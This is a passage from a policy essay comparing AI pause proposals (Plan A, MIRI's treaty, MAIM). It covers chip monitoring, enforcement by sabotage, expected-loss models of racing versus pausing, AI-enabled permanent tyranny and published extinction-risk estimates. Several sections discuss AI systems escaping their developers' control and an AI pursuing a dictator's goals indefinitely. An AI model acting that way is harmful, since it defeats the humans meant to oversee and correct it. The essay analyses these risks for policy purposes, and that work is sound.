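Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments bring nearly all AI chips into data centres that each can inspect. Companies then train more capable systems under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and use those systems, inside heavily guarded data centres, to work on alignment. Companies publish their training methods but keep their models' weights (the numbers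 a model learns in training) secret.

Plan A prefers this to a complete stop, mainly because it doesn't expect any deal to last. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ended after about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran collapsed much sooner. If a halt collapses after ten years in which nobody has worked with more advanced systems, the race resumes with little gained. According to passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Plan A accepts that a full stop would be better if the deal were stable and if training more capable systems early did little for safety. Its disagreement with MIRI is largely about whether those two conditions hold.

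*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's co-authors, puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent with a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A, 50 percent with a crude ten-year slowdown enforced by harsh limits on computing power, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the 95 percent assumes that events follow the scenario. The essay also gives the deal about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, and puts the risk that a secret project overtakes it at around 20 percent. If the two dangers are independent, the deal has about a 40 percent chance of escaping both. So 95 percent is much too high an estimate of the chance that things go well once governments have signed.

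Any delay also postpones the good that AI could do. MIRI's treaty would preserve existing models and many specialised uses but give up whatever more general systems could add. Plan A gives up less. Alexander expects triple-digit annual growth and a cure for cancer by 2035 under its slower pace, though this is hard to take as more than a hope. Kokotajlo told Semafor that people can enjoy such growth only if they avoid the risks that come with it. This is a good argument for humanity as a whole, since extinction would end the benefits permanently, but it is less comforting to someone who would die of a curable disease during the delay. Alexander also thinks that a very long delay could raise the total risk, because advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

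### Finding secret projects

Both plans rely on how few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors can watch these companies and follow new chips to their destinations. To find existing chips, governments would use sales records, electricity consumption and spies. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5 percent of them and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. But the team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

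Publishing research helps governments check on each other, but it also helps secret projects. Plan A's co-author estimates that a covert team could use 38 percent of all AI progress if companies published their methods, but only 7 percent if they guarded them closely. With that much secrecy, though, the public and outside experts would learn almost nothing about whether the systems were safe.

Alexander describes Plan A as a deal that works even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that each side would still have to trust the initial declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the people who settle disputes. He adds that, according to the plan's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, although the scenario has them working worldwide in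 about three years. MIRI would work around the missing technology by starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. That could start sooner, but it would require China and the United States to let each other's officials into some of their most sensitive buildings.

A hidden AI project would matter more under a pause than a few hidden warheads would have under START. Each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a few more would hardly have changed the balance. During a pause, even a small project would be catching up with developers that had stopped.

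### The danger when a pause ends

Under Plan A, the number of chips keeps growing while software progress slows. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this could make a broken deal more dangerous than no deal. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. Governments would also have a stock of published but forbidden algorithms that anyone who broke the deal could use immediately.

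Some algebra shows when this objection succeeds. Let p be the chance of loss of control without a pause, h the chance if the pause holds, c the chance if it collapses, and b the probability that it collapses. The pause lowers the overall risk if

b × c + (1 − b) × h < p

Suppose p is 20 percent, h is 2 percent, and the pause is as likely to collapse as to hold. If a collapse raises the chance of disaster to 30 percent, the overall risk with a pause is 16 percent, so pausing is safer. If a collapse raises it to 50 percent, the overall risk is 26 percent, so not pausing is safer. The figures are invented, but they show why Davidson thinks his objection should worry optimists more than pessimists. For someone who already puts p at 99 percent, a collapse can add at most one percentage point to the risk.

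Davidson would first freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies had come to depend on. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. MIRI's treaty has a milder version of the same problem, because it leaves existing chips in place and a state that broke out of the treaty could use them. Scher and colleagues say that if countries dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. They left dismantling out of the treaty to make it more acceptable.

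### The threats behind an agreement

Under MIRI's treaty, a government accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council can then order extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence of a superintelligence project and milder measures have failed, members may sabotage it, seize its chips or attack its data centres, even if the country never signed. They must stop once the project stops, and they may not annex territory. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a member may leave with 12 months' notice, but the others can use that time to make sure the departing member doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

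The Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so each could block a finding against itself or a short-notice inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the inspection procedure comes, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's own council vote to stop it. MIRI's treaty could work as written against smaller countries, but its enforcement between the United States and China depends on what each is willing to do alone.

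This is close to MAIM, but the treaty would help with two of MAIM's main weaknesses by giving both sides more information and a numerical limit that neither may exceed. It leaves open whether China would attack an American data centre, or the United States a Chinese one, at the risk of nuclear war.

Plan A is meant to make that decision easier. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival's forces could reach them quickly. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips to keep the other from seizing them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo also describes "kill switches" that each country would hold over the other's chips. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

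Davidson thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons counts against the plan. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing it would lose its own, so the fear of retaliation that deterred nuclear attacks would discourage China from enforcing the deal. It might prefer to keep its chips and join the race. Enforcement would also have to cover chip factories and robots, and by the late 2030s that could mean destroying most of both countries' physical economies. Plan A's co-author expects the losses to be small, because each country would keep an agreed reserve of chips out of its rival's reach. That seems plausible for the first few years, but much less so once most of the economy runs on the new data centres.

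Nuclear disarmament had a similar problem. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1962 that countries that gave up their nuclear weapons would still know how to make them, so a disarmed world would need a way to deter a race to rearm.

Racing, sabotage and an agreed pause therefore have more in common than their supporters' arguments suggest. MIRI's treaty authorises the kind of sabotage that MAIM threatens. MIRI also suggests that states threatening sabotage would need to monitor each other so closely that they might end up with something like an Off Switch. Plan A depends partly on an American lead. It expects China to sign because China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The paper argues that a deal would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead, but that lead also gives Americans a reason not to sign.

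### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government had agreed to anything like these plans by early December 2026. The most prominent diplomatic step was the Paris Call of 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accepted that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. They promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

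MIRI's proposed path to a treaty begins with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each country starts tracking its own chips. Later, the two governments would warn each other of large training runs before negotiating limits. The Paris Call can't serve as the first step because neither government is part of it. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported, but his call is not binding.

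Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle, since American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back production. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed the idea of guidance from regulators. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed later that month could face the same obstacle if companies negotiated them privately. Limits set by law or treaty would largely avoid it, because the companies would be obeying a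 government rather than making a deal with each other.

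## What unilateral restraint removes, and how bad domination would be

Unilateral disarmament and a unilateral pause fill the same row in the two policy tables, but they don't remove the same dangers. A two-sided nuclear war requires two arsenals, so one superpower could make it impossible by disarming, as Sinnott-Armstrong pointed out when he set out the case against deterrence. But a single developer can lose control of an AI system. If the United States pauses and China does not, a Chinese system may still escape its developers' control, and Americans would be in as much danger as if the system were American.

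Racing also differs from deterrence because the winner's own AI system can cause the catastrophe, even if the rival gave up years earlier. A superpower with more warheads than its rival faced other dangers, but it did not have to fear that its warheads would develop aims of their own.

### The cost of racing and the cost of pausing

A small model can include both differences. Let the loss from human extinction be 1 and the loss from domination be d. If d is 0.1, a 10 percent chance of extinction is exactly as bad as certain domination. (Some of the letters below had other meanings in earlier formulas.)

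A state that races loses control with probability r, which the model counts as extinction. If it keeps control, the rival may still come to dominate, with probability w. The expected loss from racing is

r + (1 − r) × w × d

A state that pauses suffers no loss in this model unless the rival builds superintelligence, which has probability q. A rival that builds it loses control with probability s, and otherwise dominates. The expected loss from pausing is

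q × [s + (1 − s) × d]

Pausing is therefore better when

q < [r + (1 − r) × w × d] / [s + (1 − s) × d]

If s and w were both zero, the ratio would be 1/d, as in the earlier break-even rule. The next table uses invented values. Each side has a 10 percent chance of losing control of what it builds (r = s = 0.10), and a state that races and keeps control still has a 20 percent chance of being dominated (w = 0.2).

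| Badness of domination (d) | Expected loss from racing | Expected loss from pausing | Pausing is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.102 | 0.109 × q | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.190 × q | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.190 | 0.550 × q | 0.35 |

When d is very small, nearly all the expected loss comes from extinction, and that risk is 10 percent whoever builds. Pausing is then better unless the rival is almost certain to build, because it offers some chance that nobody will. As d rises, the chance of domination matters more. That chance is 90 percent if a state pauses and the rival builds, but 18 percent if the state races. A state that is sure its rival will build should race at every value of d in the table, although the advantage is tiny at 0.01.

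The result also depends on how careful the rival is. The next table gives the limit on q for different values of s, with r still at 0.10 and w at 0.2.

| Rival's chance of losing control (s) | d = 0.01 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pausing always better | Pausing always better | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | Pausing always better | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

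The row with s at zero most closely resembles nuclear disarmament, because a pause then removes the greater disaster completely. The value of s matters a lot to someone who cares almost entirely about extinction, but someone who sets d at 0.5 gets nearly the same answer in every row.

People disagree about whether China would be more or less careful than the United States. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a Chinese lead would probably make loss of control more likely, partly because fewer people in China work on the problem. A 2026 LessWrong essay, *China won't win the AI race*, suggests the opposite, because a party preoccupied with staying in power has strong reason to fear a system it can't control.

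The model leaves out factors that could change the answer. It treats q as fixed, although a rival's choice may depend on ours. It also counts only the racer's own system as a source of extinction. If both countries finish their systems, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one country does is 19 percent. With r at 0.19 and d at 0.1, pausing is better even if the rival is certain to build.

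The model also omits war, although racing could provoke a preventive attack. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that a race can leave both countries worse off than before, even if one gains power relative to the other. But the model favors pausing by assigning no loss to a pause that the rival matches, even though the danger could return when the pause ended.

### Better dead than Red

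Read literally, "Better dead than Red" means that d is greater than 1. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang interpret the slogan more weakly, as saying that losing to an adversary was worse than *risking* nuclear war. They write that if several powers accepted the risk of losing control of AI for the same reason, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

The weaker view doesn't require anyone to think domination is worse than extinction. In the case most favourable to racing, the rival will certainly build superintelligence and certainly control it. With w still at 0.2, racing is then better if r is below about 0.8 percent when d is 0.01, below about 8 percent when d is 0.1, and below about 44 percent when d is 0.5. An official with the quite moderate view that domination is an eighth as bad as extinction would therefore accept a 10 percent chance of losing control.

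Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues want the accepted risk of losing control of AI to stay near Compton's figure. In the AI case described above, however, someone who refused any higher risk would have to think extinction was roughly 270,000 times as bad as domination. Compton's threshold is much easier to defend when waiting does little harm, so the proposal depends on deterrence or an agreement to keep governments out of situations where waiting is dangerous.

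The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* explains the gamble differently. The whole world shares the risk of extinction, but only the winner gets supremacy, so a state will treat the risk as fixed and race anyway. But a state that causes human extinction kills its own citizens too, so even a selfish government has reason to count r in full, unlike a factory owner who can profit from polluting and leave most of the harm to other people. The risk is fixed only if the rival is going to run it anyway, so the argument again depends on q and s.

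### Whether tyranny could become permanent

McMahan preferred Soviet domination to nuclear war partly because he thought the domination would not last forever. That was reasonable to believe about any government of his time. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to some combination of foreign defeat, resistance at home, and successors who changed course after a leader died or stepped down. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four.

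AI could weaken each of these forces. A large technological lead would protect a regime from foreign enemies, and automated surveillance could find dissidents before they organised. An AI system could also keep pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death, using error-correcting software and multiple copies to stop those goals from drifting. Amodei adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people will only be so cruel, but a regime with armed drones would not depend on human enforcers.

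Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives further reasons why domination might last. New inventions have often weakened the powerful, but that would stop if a civilisation one day invented every major technology. Rulers with much better forecasts would also make fewer of the mistakes that lose them power. If settlers in space could defend whole star systems against any attack, nobody could conquer them. All this is highly speculative, but the argument about Soviet rule included no comparable way for domination to last.

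80,000 Hours describes life under a permanent totalitarian regime as potentially "as bad (or even worse) than extinction". Suppose that permanent domination has a loss of 1 and temporary domination a loss of 0.01. Then d is about 0.11 if domination has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent, and about 0.5 if the chance is 50 percent. In the first table, that increase in d lowers the limit on q from about 0.6 to 0.35. Two people who agree about how bad tyranny is can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how long tyranny would last.

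None of the few estimates of the danger fits the formula. 80,000 Hours gives a 25 percent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible over roughly the next century, a 25 percent chance that someone will then try for it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed, which multiply to about 0.3 percent. But d describes what happens once a rival controls superintelligence and dominates. By then, permanent rule is possible and much of what an attempt needs to succeed is in place, so the chance of permanence must be well above 0.3 percent, though the calculation doesn't show how far above.

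The economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand. He lowered the estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not shrink, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country is left. This risk matters for an agreed pause too, since a world authority strong enough to police AI could fall into a dictator's hands.

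*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* tentatively predicts fairly high average welfare under permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party, because rulers whom nobody could overthrow would have less need to repress people. The essay concedes that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely become less repressive. It still concludes that such a future would miss most of its potential value, because moral progress would slow under a few leaders. If we judge this future by the welfare of the people living in it, it would be far better than extinction and d would be small, but d might be close to 1 if we judge it by what humanity could have achieved.

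The formula should also count how much worse domination by the rival would be than what would otherwise happen, which may not be a flourishing democracy. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race* doubted that an American victory would put democracy in charge, rather than whoever held office at the time. Amodei, like Katzke and Futerman, worries that leaders of a democracy could use AI to seize power at home.

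Some of the harm would happen whoever won the race. Amodei warns that even with a balance of power, each autocracy could use AI to repress its own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. China could do this without winning, because it could build, buy or steal the technology a few years later. Repression inside China therefore belongs in both rows of the table and gives little reason to race, unless the United States means to use its victory to change the Chinese government.

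### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

In the model so far, a rival with a controlled superintelligence always dominates. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most contests but would still be constrained by their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could ignore those weapons and do as it liked.

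Aschenbrenner's example of what a lead can do belongs to the lower level. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and Iraq lost at least 20,000, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

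In an 80,000 Hours interview in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advanced AI. An attacker could try to escape retaliation by destroying every enemy weapon at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down any surviving missiles.

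AI would help with all three tasks, but each would remain very hard:

- **Submarines.** An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean for vessels built to be silent. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. Defenders could add decoys, including underwater speakers that play recordings of a submarine.
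- **Mobile launchers.** Russia and China carry some missiles on trucks. AI could search satellite images for them much faster than human analysts can, but defenders could respond with dummy trucks or nets over the roads.
- **Missile defence.** Interceptors would have less than 30 minutes to hit objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys cost less than interceptors.
- **Launch orders.** Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed.

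The attacker would have to succeed at nearly everything at once, without a rehearsal. A president would be launching hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an untested system's report that it could find all of China's nuclear weapons. AI might even make that report less trustworthy. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI could help deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine".

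Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that economic or technological superiority is enough to control a nuclear power. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. The main exception they allow is that if AI improved faster than other countries could adapt, those countries' weapons might be vulnerable for a time. Better analysis of existing satellite and signals data would be especially dangerous, because rivals might not know anything had changed.

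Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation is less confident that the defender will keep its advantage. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that nuclear arsenals have been protected by the cost of attacking them. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, building missiles is cheaper than stopping them. AI that automated engineering might cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, which would reverse the advantage. The leading country could then afford radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale thinks this could make a disarming attack realistic by the mid-2030s.

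The weak point is Pimpale's estimate that costs would fall tenfold. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI eliminated both expenses, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall also requires much cheaper components and production. Pimpale expects these, partly because some satellite parts that sell for over $100,000 contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. That may be right, but other countries would see thousands of new satellites and interceptors going up and would have time to respond, perhaps by building more weapons or attacking the leader's AI projects. Deterrence could therefore survive while the world became more dangerous.

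Amodei argues that the stakes are too high to rely on the nuclear deterrent, though he does not claim that AI will defeat it. He adds that a country might fall under foreign control through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Better submarines would not prevent this, so it is a real gap in the argument from deterrence. But this route to domination is much slower and less certain than a disarming attack, and governments would have more opportunity to notice it.

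If nuclear deterrence might prevent domination, d should be multiplied by the chance that a controlled superintelligence would still lead to it. Someone who thinks domination would be half as bad as extinction, but gives it only a one-in-five chance, should use 0.1 instead of 0.5 in both formulas. In that case, w stands for the chance that the rival gets a controlled superintelligence first. With the earlier values, the limit on q rises from 0.35 to 0.62.

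The discount is smaller for countries without nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. An American official who counts only Americans will therefore estimate a lower d than one who also counts the people of Southeast Asia.

### The benefits that a pause would delay

The best result of the nuclear arms race was that no nuclear war happened. An AI race could end with a controlled superintelligence that makes people far richer and healthier, and the formula leaves out that benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI's benefits with nuclear energy, but a country could give up its warheads and keep its power stations. Pausing frontier AI while keeping the benefits of more advanced systems is much harder. Amodei suggests that powerful AI could sustain economic growth of 10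 to 20 percent a year, which would double the size of an economy in about seven years at the lower rate and in under four at the higher.

To include this, let f be the benefit that a pause gives up, on the same scale as the losses. A state that races receives this benefit only if it keeps control and avoids domination. The chance of that is 72 percent in the example, so racing's expected loss falls by 0.72 × f. If d is 0.1 and f is 0.05, the limit on q falls from 0.62 to 0.43. If f is above about 0.16, racing is better even if the rival will never build.

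The size of f depends on how long the pause lasts and whom one counts. A ten-year delay could be fatal for a patient waiting for a cure, but humanity as a whole might lose very little. If people would otherwise survive for a million years, and each year counts equally, ten years are 1/100,000 of what extinction would destroy. The same reasoning makes a few decades of foreign rule look small, but it doesn't apply to a tyranny that never ends, or to a permanent loss of AI's benefits if the pause never ends.

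## Whether the odds of AI catastrophe can be estimated better than those of nuclear war

The formulas for racing and pausing need real probabilities, and the examples so far have used invented ones. History provides at least some basis for estimating the odds of nuclear war. Rival states have held nuclear weapons since the first Soviet test in August 1949, and in those 77 years they have not fought a nuclear war.

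### What 77 years without nuclear war can rule out

Suppose that nuclear war has the same chance p of starting every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through 77 years is then

(1 − p)^77

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 3.8% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis that gave the actual outcome less than a 5 percent chance. By that standard, 77 years of peace rule out a constant annual risk of war above about 3.8 percent. But such a record would be unsurprising at either 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Someone who initially thought those two rates equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely as the higher. Over the next century, the lower rate would mean about a 10 percent chance of war, and the higher about 63 percent.

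The risk of nuclear war has not been constant. If the chance of war was 50 percent during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the upper end of President Kennedy's estimate, and zero in every other year, the chance of reaching 2026 without a war was 50 percent, about the same as with a steady risk of 1 percent a year. These two histories fit the evidence equally well but imply very different risks for next year. The 77 years are evidence only about the total risk over the whole period, so estimating an annual rate requires an assumption about how that risk was spread out. Earlier years also affect the risk in later ones, since a frightening crisis can make governments more careful and a quiet decade can make them careless.

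If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive to look back would see unbroken peace, however dangerous the period had been. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Ruhl (2023) does not think this is a strong objection to estimating the odds, because many possible nuclear wars would leave survivors. But he compares humanity to the winners of a coin-flipping contest, who should not conclude much about their skill from winning.

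### Surveys and fault trees

In the largest survey of nuclear experts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent, the median superforecaster 1 percent, and a sample of the American public 10 percent.

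Williams and colleagues also converted several older surveys into annual rates. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median answer was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2 percent a year. No attack came, but we can learn little from that about whether the experts were right, because an event with a 20 percent chance usually doesn't happen. Ruhl points out that forecasting owes its reputation to questions that are resolved often enough to measure forecasters' accuracy, and questions about nuclear war are not.

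The main alternative to asking people is to build a model. A *fault tree* starts from a disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses one to model a war that begins when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Typically, a satellite or radar picks up something that looks like a missile. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm it, officers hold a threat assessment conference. If they are confident enough, they brief the president, who may have less than half an hour to decide whether to launch. War follows only if the alarm passes every stage and the president orders a launch.

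Data exist for some of these stages. Barrett and colleagues used the rate of false alarms in American systems between 1977 and 1983. Past causes of false alarms include weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and training tapes loaded at the wrong time. But no one has observed how often a president would believe a serious false alarm, so that figure has to come from judgement. They ran the model many times with different plausible values and got a median risk of 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. The top of that range is 350 times the bottom, and the model leaves out deliberate attacks and unauthorised launches. The peaceful record is some evidence against the top of the range, since at 7 percent a year the chance of 77 years without a war would have been about 0.4 percent.

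Martin Hellman of Stanford University also estimates the risk of a full-scale war at roughly 1 percent a year, with a range from 0.3 to 3 percent. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he describes the method as analysing the sequences of events that could end in a major war, and says that a thorough version for nuclear deterrence still needs much more research.

| Source | Event | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|
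| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| 12 experts on catastrophic risk, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.05% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Inadvertent war between the United States and Russia | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | 1% (0.3% to 3%) |
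| Experts in Williams and colleagues | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.25% |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | About 0.05% |

The estimates vary partly because they cover different events, and a single bomb used in combat is much more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. The agreement around 1 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because the estimates share some of the same guesses. Barrett and colleagues drew on Hellman's work for the chance of a crisis, and on the 2005 survey for the chance of a terrorist attack that one country might mistake for the other's missiles.

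### Whether a small annual risk makes war inevitable

In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". The decade passed without one, but others have made the same argument over longer periods. They say even a small annual risk will add up to near certainty if people run it for enough years, just as someone who keeps flipping a coin will eventually get heads.

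The political scientist Joseph Nye rejects the comparison in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). Coin flips are independent, he argues, whereas human decisions are more like loaded dice, because one result can change the odds of the next. The chance of war was lower in 1963 precisely because it had been so high in 1962. He also cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1 percent this year, and each year governments cut it to 80 percent of what it was the year before, the total for all time is

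1% × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 1% / (1 − 0.8) = 5%

Nye thinks "we can live moral lives with that probability".

Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, defends the opposite view. Rendall argues that any event with a constant chance of happening is all but inevitable in the long run, even if humans cause it. We can be confident that a city with ten murders a year will have another within a decade unless something drastic changes, even though every murder is somebody's choice. Rendall thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. Nye wrote in 1986 that in eight thousand years humanity might have other worries and might have colonies in space. Rendall replies that the history of the Cold War does not suggest we have nearly that long.

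Rendall's conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly where it is. He accepts that war might never come if peace spread between the great powers or new technology made nuclear weapons irrelevant. Nye's reassurance depends on governments lowering the risk and never letting it rise again. Garwin's path would require the risk to fall to about 0.1 percent within ten years and 0.01 percent within twenty. Neither the surveys nor the state of arms control suggests that anything like this is happening, so Rendall's argument about the present course is stronger than Nye's.

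He is less convincing when he treats the eventual certainty of war as a reason for alarm. War is certain in the end if the annual risks add up to an unlimited total, but that total can grow extremely slowly. If the risk were 1 percent in the first year, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third, and so on, war would be certain eventually, yet the chance of one in the next million years would be only about 13 percent. The danger depends on how fast the risk falls. Nye's point about dependence doesn't settle how fast that is, because the caution that follows a crisis can fade. Rendall recalls that NASA officials became relaxed about small design flaws after many successful shuttle flights, until the *Challenger* disaster of 1986.

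The dispute matters for the nuclear policy table because the value of p depends on the period chosen. If the Soviet Union was going to exploit American disarmament, it would probably have done so within a decade or two, while the cumulative chance of war under deterrence would have kept rising. A defender of deterrence who compares the two chances over 20 years and a critic who compares them over 200 could therefore both be right.

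### The estimates for AI

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation post accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, so his figure is about systems that do not exist yet.

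Most other well-known estimates are also personal judgements. Axios reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and that Amodei has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which takes its title from the common name for such estimates, lists Hinton at about 50 percent, the AI researcher Yann LeCun at zero and Yudkowsky near 100. Hinton's figures may differ between the two sources because he changed his mind or because he was answering a different question. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human power, and there is no standard method for calculating the probability of any of them.

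Structured forecasts also disagree widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a group of concerned participants put it at 25 percent. These forecasts and the two surveys of AI researchers in the table are now several years old.

| Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
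| Concerned group in the study that Lohn cites | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 25% |
| Sceptical group in the same study | The same | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| 738 AI experts, in a survey that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes | Long-run effect "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% (median) |
| 2,778 AI experts in 2023, according to Rendall and colleagues | Power-seeking AI by 2043 | 40% of respondents thought it at least as likely as not |

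A policy table should not list the last row as the probability of catastrophe, because an AI system could seek power and fail to get it.

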